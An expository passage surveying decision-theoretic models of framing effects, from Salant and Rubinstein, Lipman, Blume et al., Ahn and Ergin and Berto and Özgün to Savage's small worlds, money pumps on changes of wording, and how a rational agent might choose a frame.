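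Suppose an observer sees a person's choices but not the frames. For each set A, she learns only which options the person chooses under at least one frame. Could she mistake this person for someone with a single fixed preference who is sometimes indifferent? Salant and Rubinstein show with three options that she sometimes couldn't. The person ranks x above y and y above z, picks the best option in a good mood, and picks the worst in a bad mood:

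| Available options | Good mood | Bad mood | Chosen in at least one mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | z | x and z |
| x, y | x | y | x and y |
| y, z | y | z | y and z |

If the person had a fixed preference and never chose y from all three options, they would have to prefer x or z to y. But they sometimes choose y over x and sometimes choose y over z, so no fixed preference produces these choices.

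Framed choices look like the result of one fixed preference if they meet two conditions:

1. Each frame gives the person a ranking of all the options, and they pick the highest-ranked one available.
2. If the person chooses x from A under some frame and x from B under some frame, there is also a frame under which they choose x from A and B combined.

The options that the person sometimes chooses from a set are then exactly those that no other option in the set beats under a single transitive preference. This preference may leave some pairs unranked, so Salant and Rubinstein strengthen the second condition to get a complete one. Under the stronger condition, if the person chooses x from A and y from B, and y is also in A, then they must choose x from the combined set under some frame. Conversely, any choices that maximize such a preference could come from a framed chooser who meets the conditions.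 The moody person meets the first condition but not the second, since they choose y from each pair but never from all three.

Someone who takes the sure program under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording meets even the stronger conditions, because there are only two options. An observer who didn't know the wording would conclude that this person is indifferent, and would miss that the wording determines the choice. Salant and Rubinstein make a similar point about someone who takes the first satisfactory item on a list. This person seems indifferent among the satisfactory items but may like some much more than others, and would benefit if the better ones came first.

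Without conditions, the model rules out nothing, since any pattern of choices could come from some set of unseen frames. The first condition can fail even when the observer knows the frame. Suppose a person notices options in the order x, y, z but has time to look at only two, and prefers z to y and y to x. When all three are available, they look at x and y and choose y. If x is removed, they look at y and z and choose z. Removing x, which they didn't choose, has changed their choice under the same frame, which can't happen if the frame gives them a ranking.

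### A welfare ranking that no frame reverses

If a person's choices depend on the frame, it is unclear which choices a policymaker should respect. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the comparisons that no frame reverses. They write x P\* y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions P\* contains no cycles, and they show that it ranks the most pairs of options of any welfare ranking that never contradicts a choice.

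In the disease problem, let s be the sure program and g the gamble. For a person who switches between them:

- under gain wording they choose s while g is available, so g P\* s is false;
- under loss wording they choose g while s is available, so s P\* g is false.

P\* therefore ranks neither program above the other. For a person who chooses the same program under both wordings, P\* ranks that program higher.

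The ranking can still be useful for people who switch. Suppose another program saves 100 people for certain, and a person never chooses it under either wording when they could save 200 for certain. P\* then ranks saving 200 above saving 100, so a policymaker could at least reject the worse program.

However, a single misleading frame can prevent P\* from ranking two options. In the marble lotteries, for example, most people chose the worse lottery when the table merged some of the colors. If one of them also chose the better lottery from the full table, P\* would rank neither above the other, although one is plainly better. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that P\* leaves some options unranked and allow for refinements. A policymaker could ignore choices from the merged table because it hides which lottery pays more. But the policymaker would be relying on arithmetic rather than the person's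 choices, and couldn't use arithmetic to decide whether to ignore the "saved" wording or the "die" wording.

Salant and Rubinstein have a more basic doubt about treating choices as a measure of well-being. In their limited-attention example, the relation that explains the choices ranks one option above another only if the person both prefers it and notices it first. The relation treats the order of preference and the order of noticing identically, although only the order of preference expresses what the person wants.

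### Missing an equivalence

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, explains some framing effects by the limits of people's reasoning. People aren't logically omniscient, which means they don't know everything that follows from what they know. In Lipman's example, a person can take either $100 or a box that contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and $200 otherwise. If the digit isn't 1, the description implies that the box contains $200, but hardly anybody who reads it would know that.

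In expected utility theory, information rules out possible states of the world. Let S(I) be the set of states in which the information I is true. If S(I) = S(I′), then I and I′ are logically equivalent, and an expected utility maximizer must have the same preferences after learning either one. Lipman concludes that framing effects are inconsistent with expected utility as long as every state is logically possible.

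His solution is to add impossible states, in which one piece of information is true and an equivalent one is false. For the box, this means a state in which the digit is 1. Suppose a person gives that state probability q and cares only about the average payout. The box is then worth

200(1 − q)

dollars to them, and they take the $100 only if q is greater than 1/2. Someone who considers all ten digits equally likely values the box at $180. If they still take the $100, they must dislike risk.

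Savage suspected in 1967 that dropping logical omniscience from his theory would always lead to paradox. One difficulty is that his approach requires a person to have sensible preferences no matter which event they learn has occurred. If impossible states count as events, this includes learning that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A. Lipman avoids this difficulty by starting only with the person's preferences after consistent information. He infers from these which equivalences the person recognizes, then adds impossible states to represent the ones they miss.

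This is possible only if the person's reasoning is orderly enough. Lipman counts one message as at least as informative as another if adding the second to the first makes no difference to the person's preferences. This relation has to be transitive, but it isn't for someone who can take only one step of reasoning. That person may deduce the second message from the first and the third from the second, but not the third from the first. The theory doesn't fit such a person, even though lack of time to think is a common reason for missing an equivalence.

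### Acts as programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, go further and start without states or outcomes. Their theory begins with tests, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the economy will be strong next year", and simple acts such as "buy 100 shares". A chooser can combine these into programs of the form

if t then a else b,

where t is a test and a and b are acts or other programs. Two tests can describe the same event and still be different pieces of text, so nothing forces the chooser to treat them alike. The axioms apply to preferences between programs, and the states and outcomes are then constructed from those preferences.

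Blume and colleagues apply this to the lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues. A simplified version needs only two tests:

- L: 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the treatment.
- D: 10 of 100 surgery patients die during the treatment.

Suppose a person prefers "if L then surgery else a" to "if L then radiation else a", but has the opposite preference when D replaces L. The act a is the same throughout, so only the choice between surgery and radiation matters. If the person doesn't connect the two tests, there are four combinations of true and false. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, produce these preferences:

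| L | D | Probability | Value of surgery minus value of radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1/4 | 0 |
| True | False | 1/4 | +1 |
| False | True | 1/4 | −1 |
| False | False | 1/4 | 0 |

When L is true, the expected advantage of surgery is proportional to 0 + 1 = 1, so the person chooses surgery. When D is true, it is proportional to 0 − 1 = −1, so they choose radiation. This person maximizes expected utility, but over a set of states that includes two impossible ones.

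Each chooser also has a "theory", a set of tests they take for granted. If this person's theory includes "L if and only if D", the two middle rows disappear. L and D are then true in the same state, so the person must choose the same treatment after either. Blume and colleagues prove that a person whose preferences satisfy their main axiom is indifferent between any two programs that are equivalent according to that person's own theory. This result replaces description invariance. The axiom also requires that preferences be transitive and that the choice between surgery and radiation when L is true not depend on what would happen if L were false.

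Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the size of a framing bias by the probability of the states in which only one of the two equivalent tests is true. In the table, this probability is 1/2, but the preferences in the example don't determine it. If the middle rows had a probability of 1/100 each and differences of +25 and −25, the person would make the same choices, but the measure would be 1/50. Bets with fixed money prizes could help estimate the probability, since a person's willingness to bet that L is true and D is false would show how likely they think that is.

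In the basic version, choosers still recognize every equivalence that follows from the meanings of "and" and "not". Blume and colleagues also relax this assumption, using impossible states like Lipman's. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) extends their approach by expressing the simplest acts in language too. Each has the form do(φ), which means making the statement φ true, and do(true) means doing nothing.

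### Listing the possibilities

People also give different answers when a description splits one possibility into several. Blume and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Johnson and others in which people would pay more for insurance that covered hospitalization for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason, even though the second policy covers at least as much.

Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, treat a frame as a list of possibilities that don't overlap and that together cover everything, known as a partition. Each possible event E has a weight ν(E). Under a list π, the person's probability for a listed event is its share of the total weight:

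P(E) = ν(E) / Σ ν(F), where the sum covers every event F in π.

The person then maximizes expected utility with these probabilities. Their tastes and the weights don't depend on the list, so a different list changes only the probabilities.

The weights of an event's parts don't have to add up to the weight of the whole event. Suppose that every hospital stay results from a disease or an accident, and that a person has the weights 4 for no hospital stay, 1 for a hospital stay, 0.8 for a stay because of disease and 0.4 for a stay because of an accident. With the list "hospital stay, no stay", the probability of a hospital stay is 1/5, or 20%. With the list "disease, accident, no stay", it is 1.2/5.2, or about 23%. The longer list makes insurance look more valuable because 0.8 and 0.4 add up to more than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, splitting the event would not change its probability.

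This theory can be tested. In the example, it predicts that the odds of a stay because of disease against no stay are 0.8 to 4, or 1 to 5, in every list that names both events. Dividing accidents into those at home, at work and on the road can change both probabilities, but if their ratio also changed, the theory would be wrong.

If each option has its own list, a person can prefer an option that pays less. Suppose one policy pays $100 for any hospital stay and another pays $100 for disease and $99 for accidents. If a person values the first with the short list and the second with the long one, the first is worth 100/5 = $20 and the second (0.8 × 100 + 0.4 × 99)/5.2 = $23. Kopylov (2015), in *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models*, points out that theories of this kind violate monotonicity, the principle that an option with better outcomes in every state is at least as good. If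 the list instead depends on which options the person is comparing, preferences can become intransitive, though they don't violate monotonicity. Ahn and Ergin's theory avoids both problems as long as a single list applies to all the options.

An experimenter controls which possibilities are printed, but not which ones the person has in mind. Safonov (2023), in *Framing and Ambiguity*, therefore studies the case where nobody can observe the frame. The theory also can't explain the disease problem, since both versions list the same two possibilities for the gamble and state their probabilities.

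### What a sentence is about

The wording affected physicians in the lung cancer study, even though a physician who reads that 90 of 100 patients survive can easily work out that 10 die. It is hard to believe that they were unaware of this equivalence in the way most people are unaware of the 10,000th digit of √2.

The philosophers Berto and Özgün (2023) argue in *The Logic of Framing Effects* that a typical framing effect doesn't come from hard calculation, complicated sentences or missing concepts. William III could believe that England could avoid war without believing that it could avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of a nuclear weapon. A physician, by contrast, has the concepts of both survival and mortality, but may not think about mortality when told that "the survival rate is 90%".

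Berto and Özgün distinguish active beliefs, which a person currently has in working memory, from passive beliefs, which are stored in long-term memory. They also give each sentence a topic in addition to its truth conditions. Two sentences can be true in exactly the same situations but differ in topic, so a person can actively believe one and not the other. Wording matters because it influences which topics are in working memory.

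The logic also limits which beliefs a person can hold without holding others that follow from them. Words such as "not", "and" and "or" add no topic of their own, and one topic can be part of another. Someone who actively believes that John is tall and handsome must therefore also actively believe that he is handsome and tall, and that he is tall. In some earlier logics of awareness, a person can be aware of any set of sentences, and so could believe "tall and handsome" but not "handsome and tall". Berto and Özgün accept that this flexibility may suit other kinds of framing, such as the effect of the order of products in an online shop.

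The logic's treatment of "not" suggests a test. "400 people will die" and "400 people will not be saved" have different topics on a natural reading, so the logic allows different responses to them. But "the program will not fail" and "it is not the case that the program will fail" have the same topic and the same truth conditions. If people understood both sentences and still reacted to them differently, a difference in topic couldn't explain the effect.

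This is a theory of belief, so it needs an extra step to account for choices. It explains how a physician could believe that patients should have surgery with a 90% survival rate without believing that they should have surgery with a 10% mortality rate, but not why thinking about mortality should make surgery less attractive.

### Explaining an effect or recording it

One way to tell whether a theory explains a framing effect is to ask whether it would fit the opposite effect equally well. Suppose that people gambled when they read about lives saved and played safe when they read about deaths, or that splitting a possibility into parts made it seem less likely:

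| Theory | Frame | Source of the effect | Fits the opposite effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salant and Rubinstein | Any irrelevant observable information | None in the general model | Yes |
| Lipman | One of several logically equivalent pieces of information | A missed equivalence | Yes |
| Blume and colleagues | The text of a test | A missed equivalence | Yes |
| Ahn and Ergin | A list of possibilities | Weights that don't add up | Yes, unless the weights are restricted |
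| Berto and Özgün | The topic a sentence brings to mind | A belief that stays inactive | Yes |

Bernheim and Rangel are not in the table because P\* judges choices and doesn't try to explain them.

Salant and Rubinstein's general model allows a choice to change with the frame but doesn't explain why it changes. Their specific examples explain more because they include a procedure for choosing. If a person takes the first satisfactory item on a list, for instance, we can predict how a new order will change the choice as long as we know which items are satisfactory. No such procedure explains why people are more likely to gamble when the options are described by how many people will die.

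Lipman, and Blume and colleagues, explain how two wordings can lead to different answers, but not which answer goes with which wording. In the table with L and D, swapping +1 and −1 makes the person choose radiation after the survival figure and surgery after the mortality figure, and all the axioms still hold. The explanation can also become circular if the only evidence that somebody missed an equivalence is that they answered differently. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) shows how to identify from a person's choices which implications they fail to perceive. That makes the claim precise, but asking people directly how many patients die if 90 of 100 survive would be a better check. If those who answer correctly still choose differently under the two wordings, simply not knowing the equivalence can't be the cause.

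DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions comes close to such a check. People's failure to notice that the two versions are equivalent could explain part of the drop in the framing gap, but it poorly explains the 10 points that remained, because "not saved" and "die" are easy to connect in that story. Berto and Özgün's theory allows for the remaining gap, since one version is still about saving people and the other about deaths.

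Tversky and Kahneman found that some people notice the equivalence and still want to answer the two versions differently. Lipman explicitly leaves such cases out. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a survey of this literature, focuses on games in which a player's utility depends directly on the language that describes an outcome. Such a model can represent someone who knows that 400 deaths and 200 survivors are the same result but dislikes the first description more, though it has to take that dislike as given.

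Ahn and Ergin's theory comes closer to predicting the direction of the effect. If the weights of the parts always add up to more than the weight of the whole, splitting an event must make it seem more likely. In a supplement (Ahn and Ergin, 2009), they work out what this restriction implies for preferences. The theory doesn't require the restriction, so the reason for expecting it has to come from psychology. For example, a list may remind people of causes they would otherwise forget.

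Prospect theory does predict the direction in the disease problem, but only after someone has specified the reference point.

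## The choice of frame that decision theory leaves open

Prospect theory can't predict anything without a reference point. Similarly, the axioms of expected utility theory can't apply until someone lists the possible actions, states of the world, and outcomes. An agent can satisfy every axiom under each of two such lists for the same problem and still make opposite choices.

### States, acts and consequences

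Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, builds the theory from three ingredients:

- A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant.
- A consequence is anything that may happen to the person.
- An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts, there are six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage expands the list to four states. The axioms constrain how the cook ranks the acts, but they don't determine which uncertainties the list of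 states should cover.

Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a frame has three similar parts, but they mean what the decision maker has in mind:

| Savage | Tversky and Kahneman | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| States | Contingencies | Savage infers probabilities from preferences; most framing experiments state them |
| Acts | Acts | For Savage, two acts with the same consequences in every state are one act; a person may see two |
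| Consequences | Outcomes | Savage's include anything the person cares about; prospect theory counts gains and losses from a reference point |

Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. The bettor can measure the outcomes from the current position, as a gain of $140 or a loss of $10, or from the start of the day, as breaking even or losing $150. Prospect theory predicts more willingness to bet when the outcomes are measured from the start of the day, and they cite evidence that long shots are most popular in the last race.

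In Savage's ideal case, a person makes one decision, how to live, and takes every possibility into account. He called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate a small world, a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions. Savage's remark was about planning a whole life in detail, although Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads him as saying that it would be ridiculous to apply the theory outside a small world. Savage did think that practical uses of the theory depend on small worlds, but he could not formulate criteria for selecting them and believed that the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience.

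A small world also treats uncertain things as if they were settled. Savage imagines Jones, who can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. "Having the convertible" looks like a consequence, but its value depends on whether Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm part of the country. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose that the vacation has a 1/2 chance of happening, and that owning the convertible is worth 3 units more than nothing if it happens and 1 unit more if it doesn't. In a small world where these are the only two prizes, Jones's bets imply that the probability of the vacation is

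(3 × 1/2) / (3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 3/4.

Jones's bets are reasonable, because a convertible is worth more to him if he gets the vacation. But suppose he uses the 75% to judge a bet that wins $100 if the vacation happens and loses $200 if it doesn't. He will expect to gain $25 on average, when the true expectation is a loss of $50. A small world gives the right probabilities only if the difference in value between the prizes doesn't depend on the event. Savage saw no way to check this without consulting the larger world, although he thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice.

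In Savage's construction, the preferences in every small world come from a single ranking of acts in the larger world, so two small worlds can't lead to opposite choices between the same two acts. Framing effects become possible when people judge each small world on its own, which they usually have to do because the larger world is too complicated.

### Two coherent frames

The argument that coherence does not guarantee description invariance has five steps:

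1. A frame F fixes the states, acts and consequences, and the agent ranks the acts in F.
2. Each axiom restricts the ranking within one frame. Transitivity, for example, relates three acts that all belong to F.
3. Description invariance relates the rankings in two frames. If F and F′ describe the same problem and m matches their acts, the agent must prefer f to g in F exactly when it prefers m(f) to m(g) in F′.
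4. An agent can satisfy all the axioms in F and in F′ and still violate the condition in step 3.
5. Coherence within each frame therefore does not guarantee description invariance.

Only step 4 needs a proof, and one example is enough. In the disease problem, let s be the number of people saved and d = 600 − s the number who die. Suppose an agent uses the utility function u(s) = √s when it reads about people saved and w(d) = −√d when it reads about deaths. The expected utilities are:

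| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | (1/3)√600 ≈ 8.2 | Sure program |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20 | −(2/3)√600 ≈ −16.3 | Gamble |

The function u is concave in lives saved, so each additional survivor adds less value than the last and the agent avoids risk. The function w is convex in lives lost, so each additional death matters less than the last and the agent seeks risk.

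The agent maximizes expected utility under either wording, so both rankings are transitive and satisfy cancellation and dominance. (Savage's full axioms also require events with arbitrarily small probabilities, which could be provided by adding a spinner to both frames.) The agent also prefers more survivors to fewer under both wordings, so only its attitude to risk differs between the two rankings.

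The two functions represent different rankings of gambles. Savage proved that if u and w represent the same ranking, then w = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. If u is concave, au + b is also concave. But w, as a function of the number saved, s, is −√(600 − s), which is convex.

This agent is more coherent than most people, who often violate cancellation even within a single wording, as in Allais's examples. The agent's case shows that correcting every error within each frame would not be enough to remove a framing effect.

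### Charging for a change of wording

Tversky and Kahneman mention the money pump, a common argument for transitivity. A person with cyclic preferences can end up paying for a series of exchanges that returns them to their original option. A trader who controls the wording can do this with only two options if the person's preference between them reverses when the wording changes.

Replace lives with dollars, so that fees and prizes have the same unit, and suppose that the agent owns a ticket with a 1/3 chance of $600:

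1. The trader describes the ticket as a 1/3 chance of gaining $600 and offers a sure gain of $200 in exchange for the ticket and a $1 fee. The agent compares √199 ≈ 14.1 with (1/3)√600 ≈ 8.2 and accepts.
2. The trader now measures everything from $600, so the agent's $200 becomes a sure loss of $400. For another $1, the trader offers to replace it with a 2/3 chance of losing $600. The agent compares −(1/3)√1 − (2/3)√601 ≈ −16.7 with −20 and accepts.

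The agent has its original ticket back and is $2 poorer. Fifty rounds would cost it $100. The fees could be much higher, since the agent would pay up to about $133 for the first exchange and about $68 for the second.

The trader's profit depends on several assumptions. The wording alone must determine which utility function the agent uses, and the agent must judge each offer without considering earlier fees or later offers. The trader must be able to supply both options and delay the draw until trading stops. If every offer used the gain wording, the agent would pay $1 for the sure option and then keep it.

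Memory helps only if the agent recognizes that it has the same ticket again. An agent that remembers paying to secure a gain and then paying to escape a loss may think it made two good exchanges. If it does recognize the ticket, it could adopt a rule never to pay for something it has given up. If it adopts this rule before trading starts, it loses only $1, but it ends up with the sure option because the first exchange used the gain wording. If it had started with the sure option and heard the loss wording first, it would have ended up with the ticket. Memory can therefore limit losses without removing the influence of the wording.

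Foresight works better, because an agent that considers both exchanges together sees that it would be paying $2 to get its own ticket back, and refuses. This requires putting both offers into one frame, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they combined two decisions into one and everybody chose the better pair.

The money pump argument also assumes that the agent ends up with the same thing it started with. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, argues that money pumps can't settle how finely to describe outcomes unless we already assume that tradable goods are the right level of description. An agent that values seeing its position as a possible gain or a way out of a loss could say that it received something for each fee.

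### Whether the theory already rules this out

A defender of expected utility theory could reply that the theory is about acts and consequences, not descriptions. For Savage, the meaning of preference rules out opposite preferences between the same two acts. He also assumes that the person never doubts a mathematical fact that logic can settle, and so can't miss the subtraction. But the reply works only if people turn both wordings into the same acts and consequences, and the axioms don't cover whether they do.

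Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, points out that to call the usual answers to the disease problem inconsistent, we have to assume that "not die" and "be saved" are equivalent and that people care only about the numbers of deaths and survivors. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes the description it receives contains everything the agent cares about, so it can't be used to judge whether that description is good. He proposes a separate theory of representation to choose the description before decision theory is applied, because if one theory did both jobs, someone could always blame a bad choice on the description.

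A separate theory for choosing a frame would have to do more than require that the frame include all relevant information. An agent that cares only about how many of the 600 people survive can get that information from either wording, so the requirement doesn't determine whether the agent should use u or w.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory removes one kind of dependence on the description. It applies to propositions, and the desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways in which p could be true, weighted by their probabilities:

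Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) Des(pᵢ).

Splitting "a hospital stay" into "a stay because of disease" and "a stay because of an accident" therefore leaves its value unchanged, so insurance can't become more valuable just because the list of what it covers is longer. The equation doesn't settle whether "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" are the same proposition. If they are, the agent must value them equally, but an agent that treats them as different can value them differently without violating the equation.

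### Distinguishing outcomes more finely

A person who answers the two versions differently might say that the outcomes are different. Mamou discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one out of politeness, because the host will eat whatever the guest leaves. These preferences look cyclic, but the cycle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

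The same strategy can make framing effects consistent. Saving 200 people could count as one outcome when described in terms of survival and as another when described in terms of deaths. But the strategy would also remove any cycle of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". If every cycle can be removed this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

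Savage was aware that strained explanations of behavior can turn the theory into a tautology. His example is a pilot who risks his life on a stunt, apparently for nothing. The behavior fits the theory if the pilot needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, and perhaps also if he needs to prove it to himself. Savage thought there was no firm rule for when such reinterpretation goes too far.

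In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may count two outcomes as distinct when, and only when, the difference between them can rationally justify a preference. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice thinks that staying home is cowardly only if it means turning down the mountains. If he is right, and cowardice makes the outcome worse, the rule lets him treat staying home rather than mountaineering as a different outcome from staying home rather than visiting Rome.

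Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb hates the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Splitting "investing in Fiat" into two outcomes, one for each alternative, would make his cyclic preferences transitive, but they still wouldn't look rational.

Broome's rule seems to reject the same strategy in the disease problem. The wording doesn't change who lives or dies, so it gives no reason to prefer one result to the other. The rule is harder to apply when a description changes how somebody feels. In another of Filipović's examples, Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether that feeling makes staying home a different outcome, and deciding seems to require a list of the feelings that count.

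The rule also adds a requirement to the theory beyond consistency, because under it some preferences are unreasonable in themselves. Filipović argues that any external rule of this kind needs its own justification. If agents instead decide for themselves which differences matter, almost any pattern of choices will satisfy the theory.

In framing problems, we can often avoid this dilemma by asking the agent to compare the two wordings of the same option. Let s₁ and g₁ be the sure program and the gamble under the "saved" wording, and s₂ and g₂ the same programs under the "die" wording. Suppose the agent prefers s₁ to g₁ and g₂ to s₂, but is indifferent between s₁ and s₂ and between g₁ and g₂. Then

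s₁ ≻ g₁ ~ g₂ ≻ s₂ ~ s₁,

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is as good as". This is a cycle even though the agent distinguishes all four outcomes. Finer distinctions therefore help only an agent that cares about the wording itself. Many of the people who discussed the disease problem with Tversky and Kahneman wanted their answers to agree, which suggests that they didn't see the difference in wording as a reason to choose differently.

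The philosopher James Dreier proposed a related test for Maurice, based on comparisons that he could imagine but never face. Filipović objects that Herb could have whatever extra preferences the test requires. The same objection applies here, since someone could sincerely prefer 200 survivors in a story about survival to the same 200 survivors in a story about deaths. The test exposes an inconsistency only in people who regard the two as equally good.

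### Adopting a standard frame

An agent could avoid the conflict by translating every problem into one standard frame. In the example, an agent that always counts survivors and uses u chooses the sure program, while one that always counts deaths and uses w chooses the gamble. Both policies satisfy invariance, so choosing the standard frame amounts to choosing an attitude to risk.

Savage used a change of frame to correct his own answers to a problem from Maurice Allais. The first choice was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage initially took the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second, a combination that is inconsistent with any utility function.

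Savage then rewrote both choices as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes. In both choices, one option pays $500,000 on each of the first eleven tickets, and the other pays $2,500,000 on ten of them and nothing on one. Savage decided he preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second answer and kept the first.

Savage saw from the table that his two answers should match, but he used his own taste to decide which one to change. Someone else could look at the same table and take the gamble both times. The table also depends on the principle of cancellation, under which he should ignore tickets 12 to 100. A person who rejects cancellation has no reason to accept the table as the standard frame.

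Another of Savage's examples involves no risk. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which raises the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. He then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and concludes that he has made an error. Thinking about the radio separately shows him that his two judgments conflict, but to call the first one an error, he has to trust the second one more. He could have concluded instead that he is usually too reluctant to spend money on radios.

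Using a standard frame also quickly becomes harder as decisions are combined, since 30 decisions with two options each give more than a billion plans to compare. The agent must also recognize when two descriptions are equivalent, an ability not assumed in the models of missed equivalence in the previous section. When little is at stake, the agent may do better to accept some inconsistency.

### Choosing the frame by expected utility

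An agent could also try to choose its frame by expected utility, treating "use this frame and follow its recommendation" as one more act. But it needs a utility function to evaluate these acts, and each frame's utility function assigns that frame the higher value. Under u, following the "saved" frame is worth 14.1 and following the "die" frame is worth 8.2. Under w, they are worth −20 and −16.3.

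When thinking takes no time or effort, no other frame can lead to a better choice than frame F, as measured by expected utility in F. Let a be the option that maximizes expected utility in F, and b the option chosen using another frame. By definition, b can't have higher expected utility in F than a.

The agent also can't pick the frame with the highest number. Utility scales have an arbitrary zero and unit, so 14.1 on one scale and −16.3 on another are not comparable. Adding 100 to w would not change any choice in that frame, but it would turn −16.3 into 83.7.

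A third utility function could settle the conflict by combining the other two. If the agent adds u and w, the sure program scores 14.1 − 20 = −5.9 and the gamble 8.2 − 16.3 = −8.1, so it prefers the sure program. If it gives w twice as much weight, the scores are about −25.9 and −24.5, so it prefers the gamble. The agent now has to choose the weights. If it must justify that choice by expected utility, it needs a fourth function, then a fifth to justify the fourth, and so on.

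This regress is harmless if the same option is best under every frame the agent considers. Otherwise, the agent has to stop at a frame it hasn't justified by expected utility. That choice need not be arbitrary, because the agent may have good reasons that are not expected utility calculations.

*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) suggests how to think about such reasons. It treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument that compares a person's decision with a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and sometimes another argument is more convincing. This view avoids the regress, because a person can judge an analogy without first calculating its expected utility. But it provides no general method for choosing between frames. The two versions of the disease problem lead to almost the same comparison with a gambler, so it is unclear how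 the analogy could favor either one.

### How Tversky and Kahneman thought people might judge a frame

Tversky and Kahneman wrote at the end of their 1981 paper that the modern theory of rational choice uses coherence as its only criterion to avoid the difficult problem of justifying values. The theory requires people to resolve inconsistencies but "offers no guidance on how to do so". It assumes that someone who carefully asks "What do I really want?" will eventually arrive at coherent preferences. Framing effects cast doubt on this assumption because the answer may depend on how the person describes the options.

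Drawing on work by James March, Tversky and Kahneman proposed adding a predictive criterion, which requires that preferences also predict how satisfied or unhappy people will be with the outcomes. A person could therefore ask "What will I feel then?" and use the frame that best represents the later experience.

This criterion could settle some conflicts that coherence leaves open. The bettor at the racetrack could ask whether tomorrow's mood will depend on the last bet or on the whole day's result. If it will depend on the whole day, the frame that starts from the $140 loss is the better guide, even though it makes the long shot more tempting. The criterion may also count against using total wealth as a standard frame for money, since Tversky and Kahneman thought people's feelings respond more to changes than to steady states.

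It is less helpful in the disease problem, where the person choosing is not necessarily one of the 600. The wording the chooser read will not change what the patients experience. An official might feel better about 200 people saved than about 400 deaths, but that is a weak reason to prefer one program to the other.

The criterion may also fail to determine which frame a person should adopt because, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves pointed out, a frame can change how people experience an outcome. Each frame could then correctly predict the feelings it produces. They called the adoption of a frame in such cases "an ethically significant act".
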